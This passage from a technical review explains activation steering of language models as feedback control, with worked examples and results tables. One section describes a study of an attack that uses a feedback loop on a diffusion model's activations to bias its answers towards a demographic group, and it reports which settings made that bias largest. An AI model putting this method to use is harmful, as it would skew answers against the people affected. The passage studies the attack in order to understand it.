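In-Distribution Steering (IDS), the method by Vogels and colleagues, starts from a different concern. It steers as strongly as it can while keeping the activation among those that normally accompany the target behaviour:

α = the largest value for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of the target examples, scaled by how much those examples vary in each direction. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of this distance, so about 5 per cent of natural examples lie beyond it. Vogels and colleagues compute the distance using only the main patterns of variation in the activations, which account for 40 per cent of the total variance. They steer only at layers where the concept direction separates the two sets of examples well.

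Suppose target examples have an average reading of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations, so the normal range is 6 to 14. If an activation is typical in every other respect, IDS moves its reading to 14, the far edge of the range. It adds 10 to a reading of 4 and 5 to a reading of 9. Unlike capping, IDS therefore also moves readings that are already in the normal range, such as the 9.

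If the activation is unusual in some other way, less deviation is allowed along this direction. For example, if it is 1.2 standard deviations off in another, independent direction, it can be at most 1.6 off along this one, because 1.2² + 1.6² = 2². The reading then stops at 13.2. If no strength can bring the activation within the limit, IDS uses the strength that brings it closest, which in this example puts the reading at 10. The condition is a quadratic equation in α, so the method can calculate the strength without a search.

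Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on written answers to prompts about hallucination, short-sighted preferences and refusal. The table shows their results averaged over six models. A success score of 1 means steering corrected every unwanted answer, and a negative score means it made things worse. Lower perplexity means more plausible text, although repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
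|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Constant addition, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Constant addition, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

IDS produced much more of the target behaviour than constant addition, with slightly less plausible text. Raising the constant would not have closed the gap, because success was lower at a strength of 1.5 than at 1. The gap was much smaller for refusal, where constant addition at a strength of 1 had an average success of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for IDS, and produced more plausible text. One fixed strength can be enough when most prompts need a similar strength.

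The poor result for MERA has implications for capping. In the version that Vogels and colleagues tested, the strength was

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / |v|²)

When v has length 1, this raises any reading below λ to λ and leaves higher readings unchanged, which is the rule for activation capping. Yet in the refusal test, perplexity reached 27.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5.4 for IDS, and Gemma 2 2B produced repeated fragments of words. Vogels and colleagues had calibrated λ on spam detection and reused it for the other tasks. The pushes stayed large through successive layers, which would happen if λ were higher than the model could naturally sustain.

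In the toxicity comparison, where the researchers chose settings that preserved the text, MERA reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B from 18.5 to 4.6 per cent and hardly changed perplexity. Such a rule can therefore be safe or destructive, depending on where the floor is. Lu and colleagues set their floor using readings along the direction they planned to cap, which is a sounder basis than a threshold borrowed from another task.

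Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to pushes that accumulate over a long answer. One way to limit accumulation is to let the strength decay as the model writes:

α at token t = α₀ × rᵗ

With a starting strength of 10 and r = 0.9, the steering strength falls to about 3.5 after ten tokens and 0.05 after fifty. This could work if the first few words determine the behaviour, as they often do in a refusal. But Pinto's agent experiments suggest that steering for refusal has to continue throughout generation in Qwen2.5 7B, so a rapid decay could remove the intended effect along with the damage. A decay schedule is also open loop, meaning that it doesn't respond to the readings. If a user's message lowers the assistant reading in the tenth turn, a strength that has been fading since the first turn will be too weak to correct it.

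## Feedback control from layer to layer

A feedback controller calculates each push from the error, the measured gap between a quantity and its set point, whereas a decay schedule is chosen in advance. Engineers usually build the push from up to three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on the latest change in the error.

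### Three terms in a small example

Suppose the reading for a concept changes from one layer to the next like this:

next reading = 0.8 × reading + 0.1 × strength + 0.02

At each layer, 80 per cent of the reading carries over, the prompt adds 0.02, and each unit of strength adds 0.1. The reading starts at 0.1 and would stay there without steering, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1. Holding it at the set point of 0.6 takes a strength of 1.0, because 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.02 = 0.6. In a real model nobody knows these numbers, so the controller has to find the strength from the error.

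With proportional control alone, the strength is a fixed multiple of the error, and the multiplier is called the gain:

strength = gain × (0.6 − reading)

| Gain | Readings after 1, 2 and 3 layers | Where the reading settles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 17 | 0.95, 0.19, 0.87 | 0.55, after many swings |
| 18 | 1.00, 0.10, 1.00 | Never |
| 19 | 1.05, 0.01, 1.15 | Never, and the swings grow |

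The reading cannot settle at 0.6, whatever the gain, because the error there would be zero, so the strength would also be zero and the reading would fall. It settles below 0.6, where the remaining error produces just enough strength to hold it steady. A higher gain leaves a smaller error but makes the controller overcorrect. At a gain of 17, the reading crosses to the other side of its settling point at every layer, and its distance from that point shrinks by only a tenth each time. After 32 layers, the full depth of Llama 2 7B, the reading is still about 0.015 from that point.

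An integral term removes the remaining error. It adds up the errors from earlier layers and multiplies the sum by its own gain. The sum grows while the reading is too low and stops changing only when the error is zero. By then the integral term alone supplies the strength of 1.0. The table shows the readings with a proportional gain P of 10, then after adding an integral gain I of 10, and then after adding a derivative gain D of 3.

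| Layer | P only | P and I | P, I and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

At layer 1 the reading is exactly on target, but the integral term still includes the first error of 0.5. It therefore applies a strength of 5, and the next reading overshoots to 1.00. The derivative term reduces the overshoot. Because the error has just fallen by 0.5, this term subtracts 1.5 from the strength, and the next reading is 0.85 instead of 1.00.

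Both controllers with an integral term eventually settle at 0.6, but they need careful tuning. With gentler gains of P = 5 and I = 2, the reading peaks at only 0.68. A derivative term does not always reduce overshoot. Adding D = 3 to these gains raises the peak slightly, to 0.69, because the slower approach gives the integral term more time to build up.

### PID Steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied these three terms to language models by treating layers as steps in time. Their method, PID Steering, uses a difference of means as its error. To make a model less toxic, for example, they take

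dₖ = mean activation for harmless text at layer k − mean activation for toxic text at layer k

and calculate the steering vector for that layer as

uₖ = P·dₖ + I·(d₀ + d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁) + D·(dₖ − dₖ₋₁)

The error is a whole vector, so the controller is designed to match the average harmless activation in every direction. Researchers can compute the difference dₖ from unsteered runs, or they can work through the layers in order, steering the toxic examples at each layer before measuring the difference at the next. Only the second method includes the effect of steering at earlier layers.

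When I and D are zero, the formula gives a multiple of the difference of means. Nguyen and colleagues therefore classify ordinary addition, ablation and a method called mean activation transport as proportional controllers. The label fits mean activation transport best, because that method recomputes the difference after each push. Ordinary addition uses differences from unsteered runs, so it doesn't measure the push's effect.

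### What the theorems assume

The theory approximates each layer by a matrix A that describes how small changes in its input change its output. The average error then follows

next error = A × (error − push) + disturbance

The disturbance is everything the average leaves out, such as differences between prompts and the curvature of the real layer. In the small example, it is the constant pull away from the set point.

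The first result is that, if no layer amplifies an error by more than a factor of M, proportional control with a gain between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M keeps the error bounded. For M = 2, this range is 0.5 to 1.5. A steady disturbance still leaves a steady error, as in the example.

The second result is that an integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that a push can counteract. The error vanishes completely only if the layers and the disturbance settle to constant values. Layers in a trained model differ, and there are only a few dozen, so the integral term is always correcting for a disturbance that has since changed.

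The proof of this result also contains a sign mistake. It bounds the error and its running sum using a two-by-two matrix, and the mistake makes the matrix's largest eigenvalue appear to be below 1, which would mean both quantities shrink. The eigenvalue is actually above 1 for any positive integral gain, so the bound grows from layer to layer. The stated condition does guarantee stability for a single reading and identical layers, so the theorem may be fixable, but it still lacks an argument for layers that differ. The next theorem, that a small enough derivative gain preserves stability, relies on the same condition.

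According to the last theorem, adding a derivative term never increases the first overshoot if there is no disturbance, the error falls smoothly before the peak, and the derivative gain is small. The proof compares the controllers with and without the derivative term over one step, as if both had arrived at the same error and running sum. But the derivative term would already have changed those values. When there is a disturbance, adding the term can raise the peak, as in the example with gentle gains, where it rose from 0.68 to 0.69.

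### Two demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a randomly initialised 150-layer Llama-style network and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each point, they projected the current error onto the initial average error to measure how much of the initial error remained. A negative value means steering has overshot.

Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term made the error overshoot to a large negative value, after which it stayed close to zero. Adding the derivative term as well made the overshoot much smaller. This matches the predicted pattern, but the untrained network contains no concepts, so the experiment tests only the mathematics, not the steering of behaviour.

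Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) give the scales of the two plots in the conference version, which has the same title. The marks on the vertical axis run from −0.20 to 0.60 for the untrained network, but from 0 to 0.01 for Qwen. The deep dip therefore seems to have occurred in the untrained network, and Qwen may have had little overshoot for the derivative term to reduce.

### Toxicity and image styles

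To test behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B continue 1,000 prompts that often lead to toxic text. They ran each method ten times. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| Mean activation transport, unsteered differences | 1.12 | 1.78 |
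| Mean activation transport, sequential | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID Steering, sequential | 0.51 | 0.72 |

PID Steering had the lowest rate in both models, and a language model acting as judge gave the same ranking. The side effects were modest. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent in Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent in Llama, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama.

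In both models, recomputing the differences after each push lowered toxicity more than the new integral and derivative terms did. In Gemma, those terms removed about two toxic continuations per 1,000. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the ten runs, the advantage over sequential transport is about 1.8 standard errors in Gemma and 2.4 in Llama, which is reasonable evidence of a small improvement.

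In a sweep of the gains on Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. The derivative term mainly helped at high integral gains, especially without a proportional term.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered the image generator FLUX.1-schnell towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles, using 512 test prompts. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, more of the images showed the style, and the change looked smooth. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, PID Steering produced more of the style than mean activation transport did. Both methods made the images match their prompts less well, and PID Steering was slightly worse.

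This comparison doesn't establish a better trade-off between style and content. The integral term adds past differences to the push, so the same nominal strength can produce a larger push. That alone would explain why the output had more style and kept slightly less of the original content. A fairer test would adjust the strengths until both methods lost the same amount of content, then compare the style.

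### Feedback on an average prompt

In PID Steering, researchers measure errors and use them as feedback only while computing the vectors. They average over training prompts, work through the layers once, and store one vector per layer. If they then apply the vectors by addition, the finished intervention is open loop, because every prompt gets the same push at each layer, whatever its readings are.

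In the small example, the controller finds a strength of 1.0 for the original prompt. Suppose another prompt contributes 0.06 per layer instead of 0.02, which gives a reading of 0.3 without steering. Reusing the stored strength of 1.0 would raise the reading to 0.8, above the set point of 0.6. An integral controller that measured the reading on this prompt would instead settle at a strength of 0.6 and hold the reading at the set point.

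Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) raise the same objection in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* and describe PID Steering as effectively open loop. They built two controllers that measure the activation while the model is running. One is an ordinary PID controller, and the other, Activation-LQR, uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering.

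### Planning pushes across layers

The regulator needs a target, a model of each layer and a cost. For the target, Skifstad and colleagues compute the difference of means at each layer k, giving a unit direction vₖ and a length μₖ. The set point for the reading is

set point at layer k = λ × μₖ

The user chooses λ, and the length μₖ adjusts the target to the scale of the layer.

This formula measures the target from zero, which can be a poor reference point. In the earlier example, formality readings averaged 40 in casual text and 43 in formal text, so μ would be 3. Setting λ = 1 would put the target at 3, far below both averages. An affine target, measured from the neutral average, would avoid this problem.

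Skifstad and colleagues model each layer with its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. Ong and colleagues used a fitted matrix in a similar way to forecast side effects. Skifstad and colleagues instead calculate the Jacobians directly from the language model, at the average activations of the target examples.

The cost penalises both errors and pushes. In its simplest form it is

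cost = sum over layers of (q × error² + r × push²)

with a separate weight for the error at the last layer. Suppose one push remains and the error would otherwise be 0.4. The cheapest push removes q/(q + r) of it, which is 0.2 if the weights are equal and 0.32 if q is four times r. The regulator therefore deliberately stops short of the target unless pushing is free.

With more layers, the calculation runs backwards from the last one, so the size of each push takes into account how later layers will change its effect. If every layer kept 80 per cent of a reading, only 11 per cent of a push made ten layers before the end would remain. A controller that minimised only the error in the final reading would therefore do most of its pushing late. The regulator's cost counts errors at every layer, so early pushes can also lower it.

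The result is a matrix Kₖ for each layer, and the steering rule is

h becomes h + (set point − vₖ·h) Kₖvₖ

The term in brackets is the current error, measured on the token that the model is processing, so this is closed-loop control. It raises readings below the set point and also lowers those above it, which a floor would leave unchanged. It has no integral term, so it does not guarantee that the error will reach zero. Skifstad and colleagues instead prove a bound on the error. The bound grows with the starting error and the inaccuracy of the linear models, and it shrinks over the layers if the controlled system damps errors quickly enough.

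### Are the layers linear enough?

A Jacobian is exact only for tiny changes around one activation. Recomputing it for every token would be very slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate the Jacobians once and reuse them. This works only if a layer responds similarly to different prompts.

To check, they computed Jacobians at 50 different activations in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored how closely the directions of largest effect matched between Jacobians, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). With unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. With prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The Jacobians in three other models also overlapped noticeably.

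The evidence supports reusing the matrices as an approximation, but it is weakest in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. In a second test, errors stayed within the theoretical bound across ten controlled runs, but the test was not demanding because the researchers had estimated the bound's constants from runs of the same kind. With unfamiliar inputs, such as Japanese prompts steered towards activations from computer code, the bound became looser, though the actual errors stayed stable.

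### Results with feedback on the current prompt

Skifstad and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the text in brackets. "Online PID" is their controller that measures the current activation.

| Model | No steering | PID Steering | Online PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
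| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (375.9) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.20 (8.8) | 0.14 (9.9) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |

Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all five. With it, perplexity rose by 37 per cent in the smaller Gemma model and more than doubled in Qwen2.5 3B, so the paper's description of the increases as minimal fits only some models. Llama 3.1 70B was harder to steer, and its toxicity fell from 5.64 to 1.12 per cent.

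The benefit of measuring the current activation varied by model. The online PID controller was hardly better than PID Steering in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but much better in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, where PID Steering had no benefit. The two controllers also use different error signals and gains, so these gaps aren't due to online feedback alone. In Qwen2.5 3B, online feedback did not protect against overly strong steering, and the text collapsed.

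A sweep over λ gives a better comparison between the two online controllers, which share the same set points. It used only highly toxic prompts, on which unsteered Llama 3 8B gave toxic continuations 39.7 per cent of the time. Diversity, measured here as the share of three-word sequences that are unique, was 0.88 without steering and falls when a model repeats itself.

| λ | Online PID, toxicity | Online PID, diversity | Activation-LQR, toxicity | Activation-LQR, diversity |
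|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.92 | 19.2% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 0.70 | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.42 | 7.6% | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.3% | 0.38 | 3.7% | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.3% | 0.83 |

At the same λ, the PID controller reduces toxicity far more than Activation-LQR but damages the text sooner. This is consistent with Activation-LQR penalizing each intervention and so staying further from its target. Comparing them at the same λ is therefore misleading. In Llama, when both reduce toxicity to around 3 per cent, Activation-LQR has a diversity of about 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the PID controller. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the PID controller did about as well as Activation-LQR, reaching 4.5 per cent toxicity with its diversity intact.

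Activation-LQR also changes toxicity more gradually, which makes λ easier to use as a control. The right setting still depends on the concept. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14 to 90 per cent and the share about church from 2 to 62 per cent. Football gained 47 points between 0.5 and 1.0 but only 2 between 2.0 and 2.5. So even when feedback controls the reading, behaviour doesn't change in proportion to it.

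Skifstad and colleagues also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by giving noncommittal answers.

| Model | Score, no steering | Score, online PID | Score, Activation-LQR | MMLU, no steering | MMLU, Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
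| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The gains in truthfulness are large, but the two Qwen models lost about seven points on MMLU. Since they got better at trick questions but worse at ordinary exam questions, they may have become more sceptical in general rather than more accurate. Part of the gain may also be specific to TruthfulQA, because the examples used to find the direction came from the multiple-choice version of that benchmark.

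### Computing cost

Most of the computation happens before the model is used. Computing the Jacobians for Qwen2.5 14B with a memory-saving method took about 4 gigabytes on top of the 13.6 the model needed. During use, the stored matrices took 2.0 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B (21 per cent of the model's own memory) and 4.7 gigabytes for Qwen2.5 14B (27 per cent).

Generation also slowed, from 47 to 34 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 22 with Qwen2.5 14B, while plain addition caused no measurable slowdown.

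Much of this overhead looks avoidable. The steering rule uses the matrix Kₖ only in the product Kₖvₖ, which is the same for every token. A developer could calculate that vector once and discard the matrix, leaving one projection and one addition per layer. The online PID controller was about as slow as Activation-LQR although its gains are single numbers, so the slowdown probably comes mainly from how the software intervenes at every layer.

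Computing the Jacobians would still take a lot of computing power for very large models. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reduces the computation by projecting activations into a smaller space and running the regulator there. It computes the gains once and reuses them for new prompts. Tuning may be a harder problem than computing power, since Skifstad and colleagues had to choose λ and the weights on errors and pushes by experiment. Raising the weight on errors lowered toxicity at every λ, but it soon made the text incoherent.

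## Holding a concept at a set level during generation

A control loop that runs over time can measure what the model writes. After each step of generation, it compares the measurement with the set point and changes the strength for the next step. The controllers in the previous section adjust the strength between layers, before the model produces its next word, so they never measure the text.

Most language models write one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens, so a feedback loop cannot correct a one-letter answer once the model has written it. Masked diffusion language models instead start with a row of blank positions and fill them over many steps. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank and makes only some of the predictions final. If an answer stays blank for 20 steps, a controller can measure the answer's probability 20 times before it becomes final.

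Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, used this property to study an attack in which someone with access to a model's activations biases its answers towards a demographic group. They also tested feedback directly by comparing constant and adjusted strengths while adding the same direction in the same places.

### Every prompt has its own threshold

Hashmi and colleagues approximate the probability of the chosen answer with a simple formula:

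next probability = γ × probability + b × strength + d

Here γ is the share of the probability that carries over to the next step, b is the prompt's sensitivity to steering, and d is the pull of the prompt itself. The small example in the previous section had the same form, with γ = 0.8, b = 0.1 and d = 0.02. At a constant strength α, the probability settles at

(b × α + d) / (1 − γ)

With those values, a strength of 1.0 brings the probability to 0.6. A prompt that is half again as sensitive, with b = 0.15, ends up at 0.85 with the same strength. To reach a set point s, a prompt needs the threshold strength

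α* = ((1 − γ) × s − d) / b

For a set point of 0.6, the threshold is 1.0 for the first prompt and 0.67 for the second.

A proportional-integral controller can find this strength without being given γ, b or d, because its integral term settles at the threshold. The table shows three prompts that start at a probability of 0.1, with a proportional gain P of 2, an integral gain I of 1 and a set point of 0.6.

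| Sensitivity b | Probability with a constant strength of 1.0 | Threshold strength | Loop after 5 steps | Loop after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

After ten steps, the loop has brought all three prompts within 0.04 of the set point, although the two more sensitive ones overshoot it for a while.

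Hashmi and colleagues prove that no constant strength can serve every prompt if some prompt's threshold is higher than the largest strength that keeps text coherent. A feedback loop does not solve this, because it would have to apply the same excessive strength to that prompt. Feedback helps when prompts also differ in how much steering they tolerate. Suppose output stays coherent up to a strength of 2.5 for the least sensitive prompt in the table, but only up to 1.8 for the most sensitive. A constant of 2.0, the minimum for the first prompt, would make the second prompt's output incoherent. The loop keeps both coherent because it never exceeds 2.3 on the first or 1.5 on the second.

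The loop must also reach the target before the answer is final, because it cannot change the answer after that. Constant steering has the same problem. If the answer became final after five steps, the middle prompt would need a constant strength of about 1.5 instead of 1.0 to reach 0.6 in time.

### Feedback against constant strength in a diffusion model

The main experiment used LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 400 questions that mention two groups of people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Each question appeared with its options in three orders, making 1,200 prompts. The controller measured the probability that the answer would name one group, with a target of 0.9. The gap is the percentage of answers naming that group minus the percentage naming the other. Outputs that did not begin with an answer letter counted as invalid.

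| How the strength was set | Gap (points) | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8 | 0.0% |
| Constant of 4, tuned | 4.6 | 2.3% |
| Constant of 3.28, the loop's average | 3.5 | 20.8% |
| One constant per prompt, from its starting probability | 4.8 | 13.1% |
| One constant per prompt, the loop's average on that prompt | 8.4 | 13.4% |
| Proportional-integral loop | 16.7 | 7.8% |

The last two rows show that changing the strength during generation mattered, as well as choosing it for each prompt. A constant set to the average strength that the loop had used on each prompt produced only half the gap. The loop lowered its strength at least once in 78 per cent of runs. Adding a derivative term did not help, and the gap was 16.0. A version that adapted the PID Steering of Nguyen and colleagues and never read the answer reached a gap of 3.1.

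The invalid outputs are harder to interpret because their number did not simply rise with steering strength. Hashmi and colleagues emphasise that steering at a constant strength equal to the feedback loop's average produced nearly three times as many invalid outputs as the loop did. But the stronger constant of 4 produced fewer than the loop, so whether feedback looks safer depends on which constant it is compared with.

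The gap also depended heavily on answer order. It was 39.5 points when the chosen answer was option A and averaged 5.3 when it was B or C, so most of the loop's success came from the third of the prompts where the answer was A.

The feedback loop worked on two of five other target groups, with gaps of 22.3 and 31.8 points, compared with 12.8 and 25.8 for a constant steering strength. On the other three groups, the outputs were invalid 60, 94 and 96 per cent of the time, and the researchers report these runs as failures. A controller that measures only the probability of an answer cannot detect that the rest of the output is degrading.

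Feedback added nothing in two other models. In LLaDA-MoE, a tuned constant strength reached a gap of 25.6 points, while the feedback loop reached 23.3. In Dream-7B, the researchers limited the strength to 1 to keep outputs valid. The loop stayed at that limit throughout, so it acted as a constant, and a constant strength per prompt did just as well. Feedback is useful when prompts need clearly different strengths and the limit is high enough to allow them.

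### Feedback on a robot arm

In a robot, a controller can measure behaviour without reading the model's internal state. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a simulated arm to move higher or faster while it carried out tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's next movement. The model runs at every time step, and the controller measures the arm's height or speed between runs.

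The researchers selected ten neurons in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, whose outputs pointed towards words such as "up" and "forward". Earlier work by Häon and colleagues had set neurons like these to a constant value. Babu and colleagues recalculated the value at each step:

value = 4 × error + 0.5 × sum of errors + 1 × latest change in error

The error is the target minus the measured height or speed. The target was either twice the arm's starting height or a speed of 30 centimetres per second. The controller kept the value between 0 and 20. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller for each task. Each one started from the first controller's behaviour and received rewards both for height or speed and for completing the task.

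The table averages the results over the four groups of tasks in a benchmark called LIBERO.

| Control | Height (m) | Tasks completed, height steering | Speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant of 5 | 0.79 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant of 10 | 0.79 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant of 20 | 0.76 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
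| PID controller | 0.79 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 0.79 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves task success while still steering effectively. Task success did hold up, but neither controller changed the average height or speed, and the speed stayed below half its target. Average height is a crude measure, because the arm has to come down to grasp things. The researchers preferred a measure that adds up how far and how long the arm stays above a threshold. On average, the PID controller raised this measure by less than 2 per cent and the trained controller left it unchanged. A constant of 5 completed about as many tasks as the PID controller. The controllers may therefore have preserved success on this benchmark mainly by having little effect. The trained controller's gain in success could come from practising the tasks, since its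 reward included completing them.

Results were better on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, where the PID controller raised the height measure from 39 to 47 and success from 40 to 46 per cent. A constant steering strength of 20 raised height by about as much but cut success to 12.5 per cent. Average speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second with the PID controller and to 21.4 with the trained controller, with no loss of success in either case. Feedback can evidently change a behaviour without ruining task performance, but no speed experiment came near the set point.

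### Homeostats in training and in generation

Both studies aim for a single value, which may be the wrong goal for an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings in Claude change with the current phrase, so holding calm at one value would remove variation that belongs in the text. A homeostat would allow this variation within a set range, as the body allows small changes in temperature.

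*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) describes a band regulator for a small language model that acts during training rather than generation. The model's hidden units contain latent variables, whose partly random values are drawn as the model computes. The regulator tracks latent energy, the average square of these variables' means. The variables carry little information when this energy is too low and become unreliable when it is too high. The training loss therefore penalises units whose energy is outside a target range, and a separate setting controls how heavily it penalises those above the range.

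The model's energy ended at about 0.05, below the target of 0.10, with about 8 per cent of units above the range. Energy was still rising when training stopped after three passes through the data, so more training might have brought it closer to the target. The model predicted text better than a comparison model, with a perplexity of 229 instead of 271. But the comparison model had no latent variables, so the difference does not show what the regulator contributed.

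During generation, a different component measures the model's uncertainty and determines whether the model answers, computes for longer, looks for more context or abstains. This component doesn't keep any variable within a set range, and no part of the system uses a concept direction. Ruffenach's result therefore concerns keeping a network's internal variables active as it learns, and provides little evidence about steering a trained model.

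Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, come closer. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B towards fear or sadness, or away from toxicity, with a controller called CLABS that runs from token to token. The size of each push is constant, and the controller changes how often it occurs:

chance of steering a token = p₀ + P × error + I × recent average error

The error is the set point minus the reading, measured in standard deviations. The chance stays between 0 and 1. The average gives more weight to recent tokens, so a long drift leads to more steering than a brief dip. The researchers tune p₀ so that steering affects a chosen share of tokens.

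Steering about half the tokens in this way produced 89 to 92 per cent of the emotional change from steering all of them, as measured by a separate emotion classifier. In a test of text quality with the toxicity direction, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when CLABS steered half the tokens, 30.2 when a random half were steered, and 41.2 when every token was. A simpler rule without memory, which steered the tokens with the lowest readings, gave 24.5, so most of the improvement over steering every token came from leaving tokens with high readings alone. Memory mattered more when only a few tokens could be steered.

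CLABS is not a homeostat, because it still steers with probability p₀ when the reading is at the set point and the recent errors average zero. It also settles slightly off its set point, because a fading average cannot fully cancel a steady error. Eshraghi and colleagues prove this for a linear approximation of the model.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares a coding agent's behaviour with examples of good and bad conduct and places it in one of three bands: aligned, neutral or deviating. It then inserts the result into the agent's prompt. It works without access to activations, so it does not steer them.

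No published study appears to have tested a controller that holds activation along an emotion or persona direction at a set level during generation. The activation capping of Lu and colleagues sets a minimum but no maximum, so it corrects activation only when it is too low.

### What a homeostat for calm would need

The simplest version would edit each token's reading without using earlier readings. If the allowed band for calm ran from 4 to 6, a reading of 3 would become 4, a reading of 5 would stay the same, and a reading of 9 would become 6. The natural way to choose the band is to use readings from conversations that went well in the setting where the model will be used.

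When a reading falls outside the band, the correction should move it only as far as the nearest edge. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* instead reflects low readings across a boundary, so that at full strength a reading 3 below the boundary ends up 3 above it. If that boundary were the lower edge of a band, the lowest readings would end up the furthest above it and could overshoot the band. For example, if the band started at 4 and ended below 7, a reading of 1 would become 7, which is too high.

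Editing each token cannot correct a behaviour that takes a sentence or more to appear, such as flattery. The controller has to measure such behaviour over many tokens, and averaging introduces a delay. Suppose an upsetting message lowers the calm reading to 2, and each unit of strength raises it by 1. The controller averages the last ten readings and adds one unit of strength at every token until that average is back above 4. This takes six tokens. By then the strength is 6 and the current reading is 8, although a strength of 2 would have been enough. The average keeps rising after the controller stops and passes 6, the top of the band. If the controller waited ten tokens between changes, it would stop at a strength of 2, but the recovery would take 20 tokens.

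The controller also needs a rule for what to do once the measurement is back in the band. If it stops pushing at once, the measurement may leave the band again, and the steering will switch on and off. If it keeps pushing, the model stays steered after the cause has gone. One compromise is to start pushing at one value and stop at another, as a thermostat does. Another is to reduce the strength slowly while checking that the measurement stays in the band.

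Following a fixed schedule for releasing the hold on a concept would be risky. Ding and colleagues found that persona drift in long coding sessions built up unevenly, and that condensing the conversation to save space did not reliably remove the drift.

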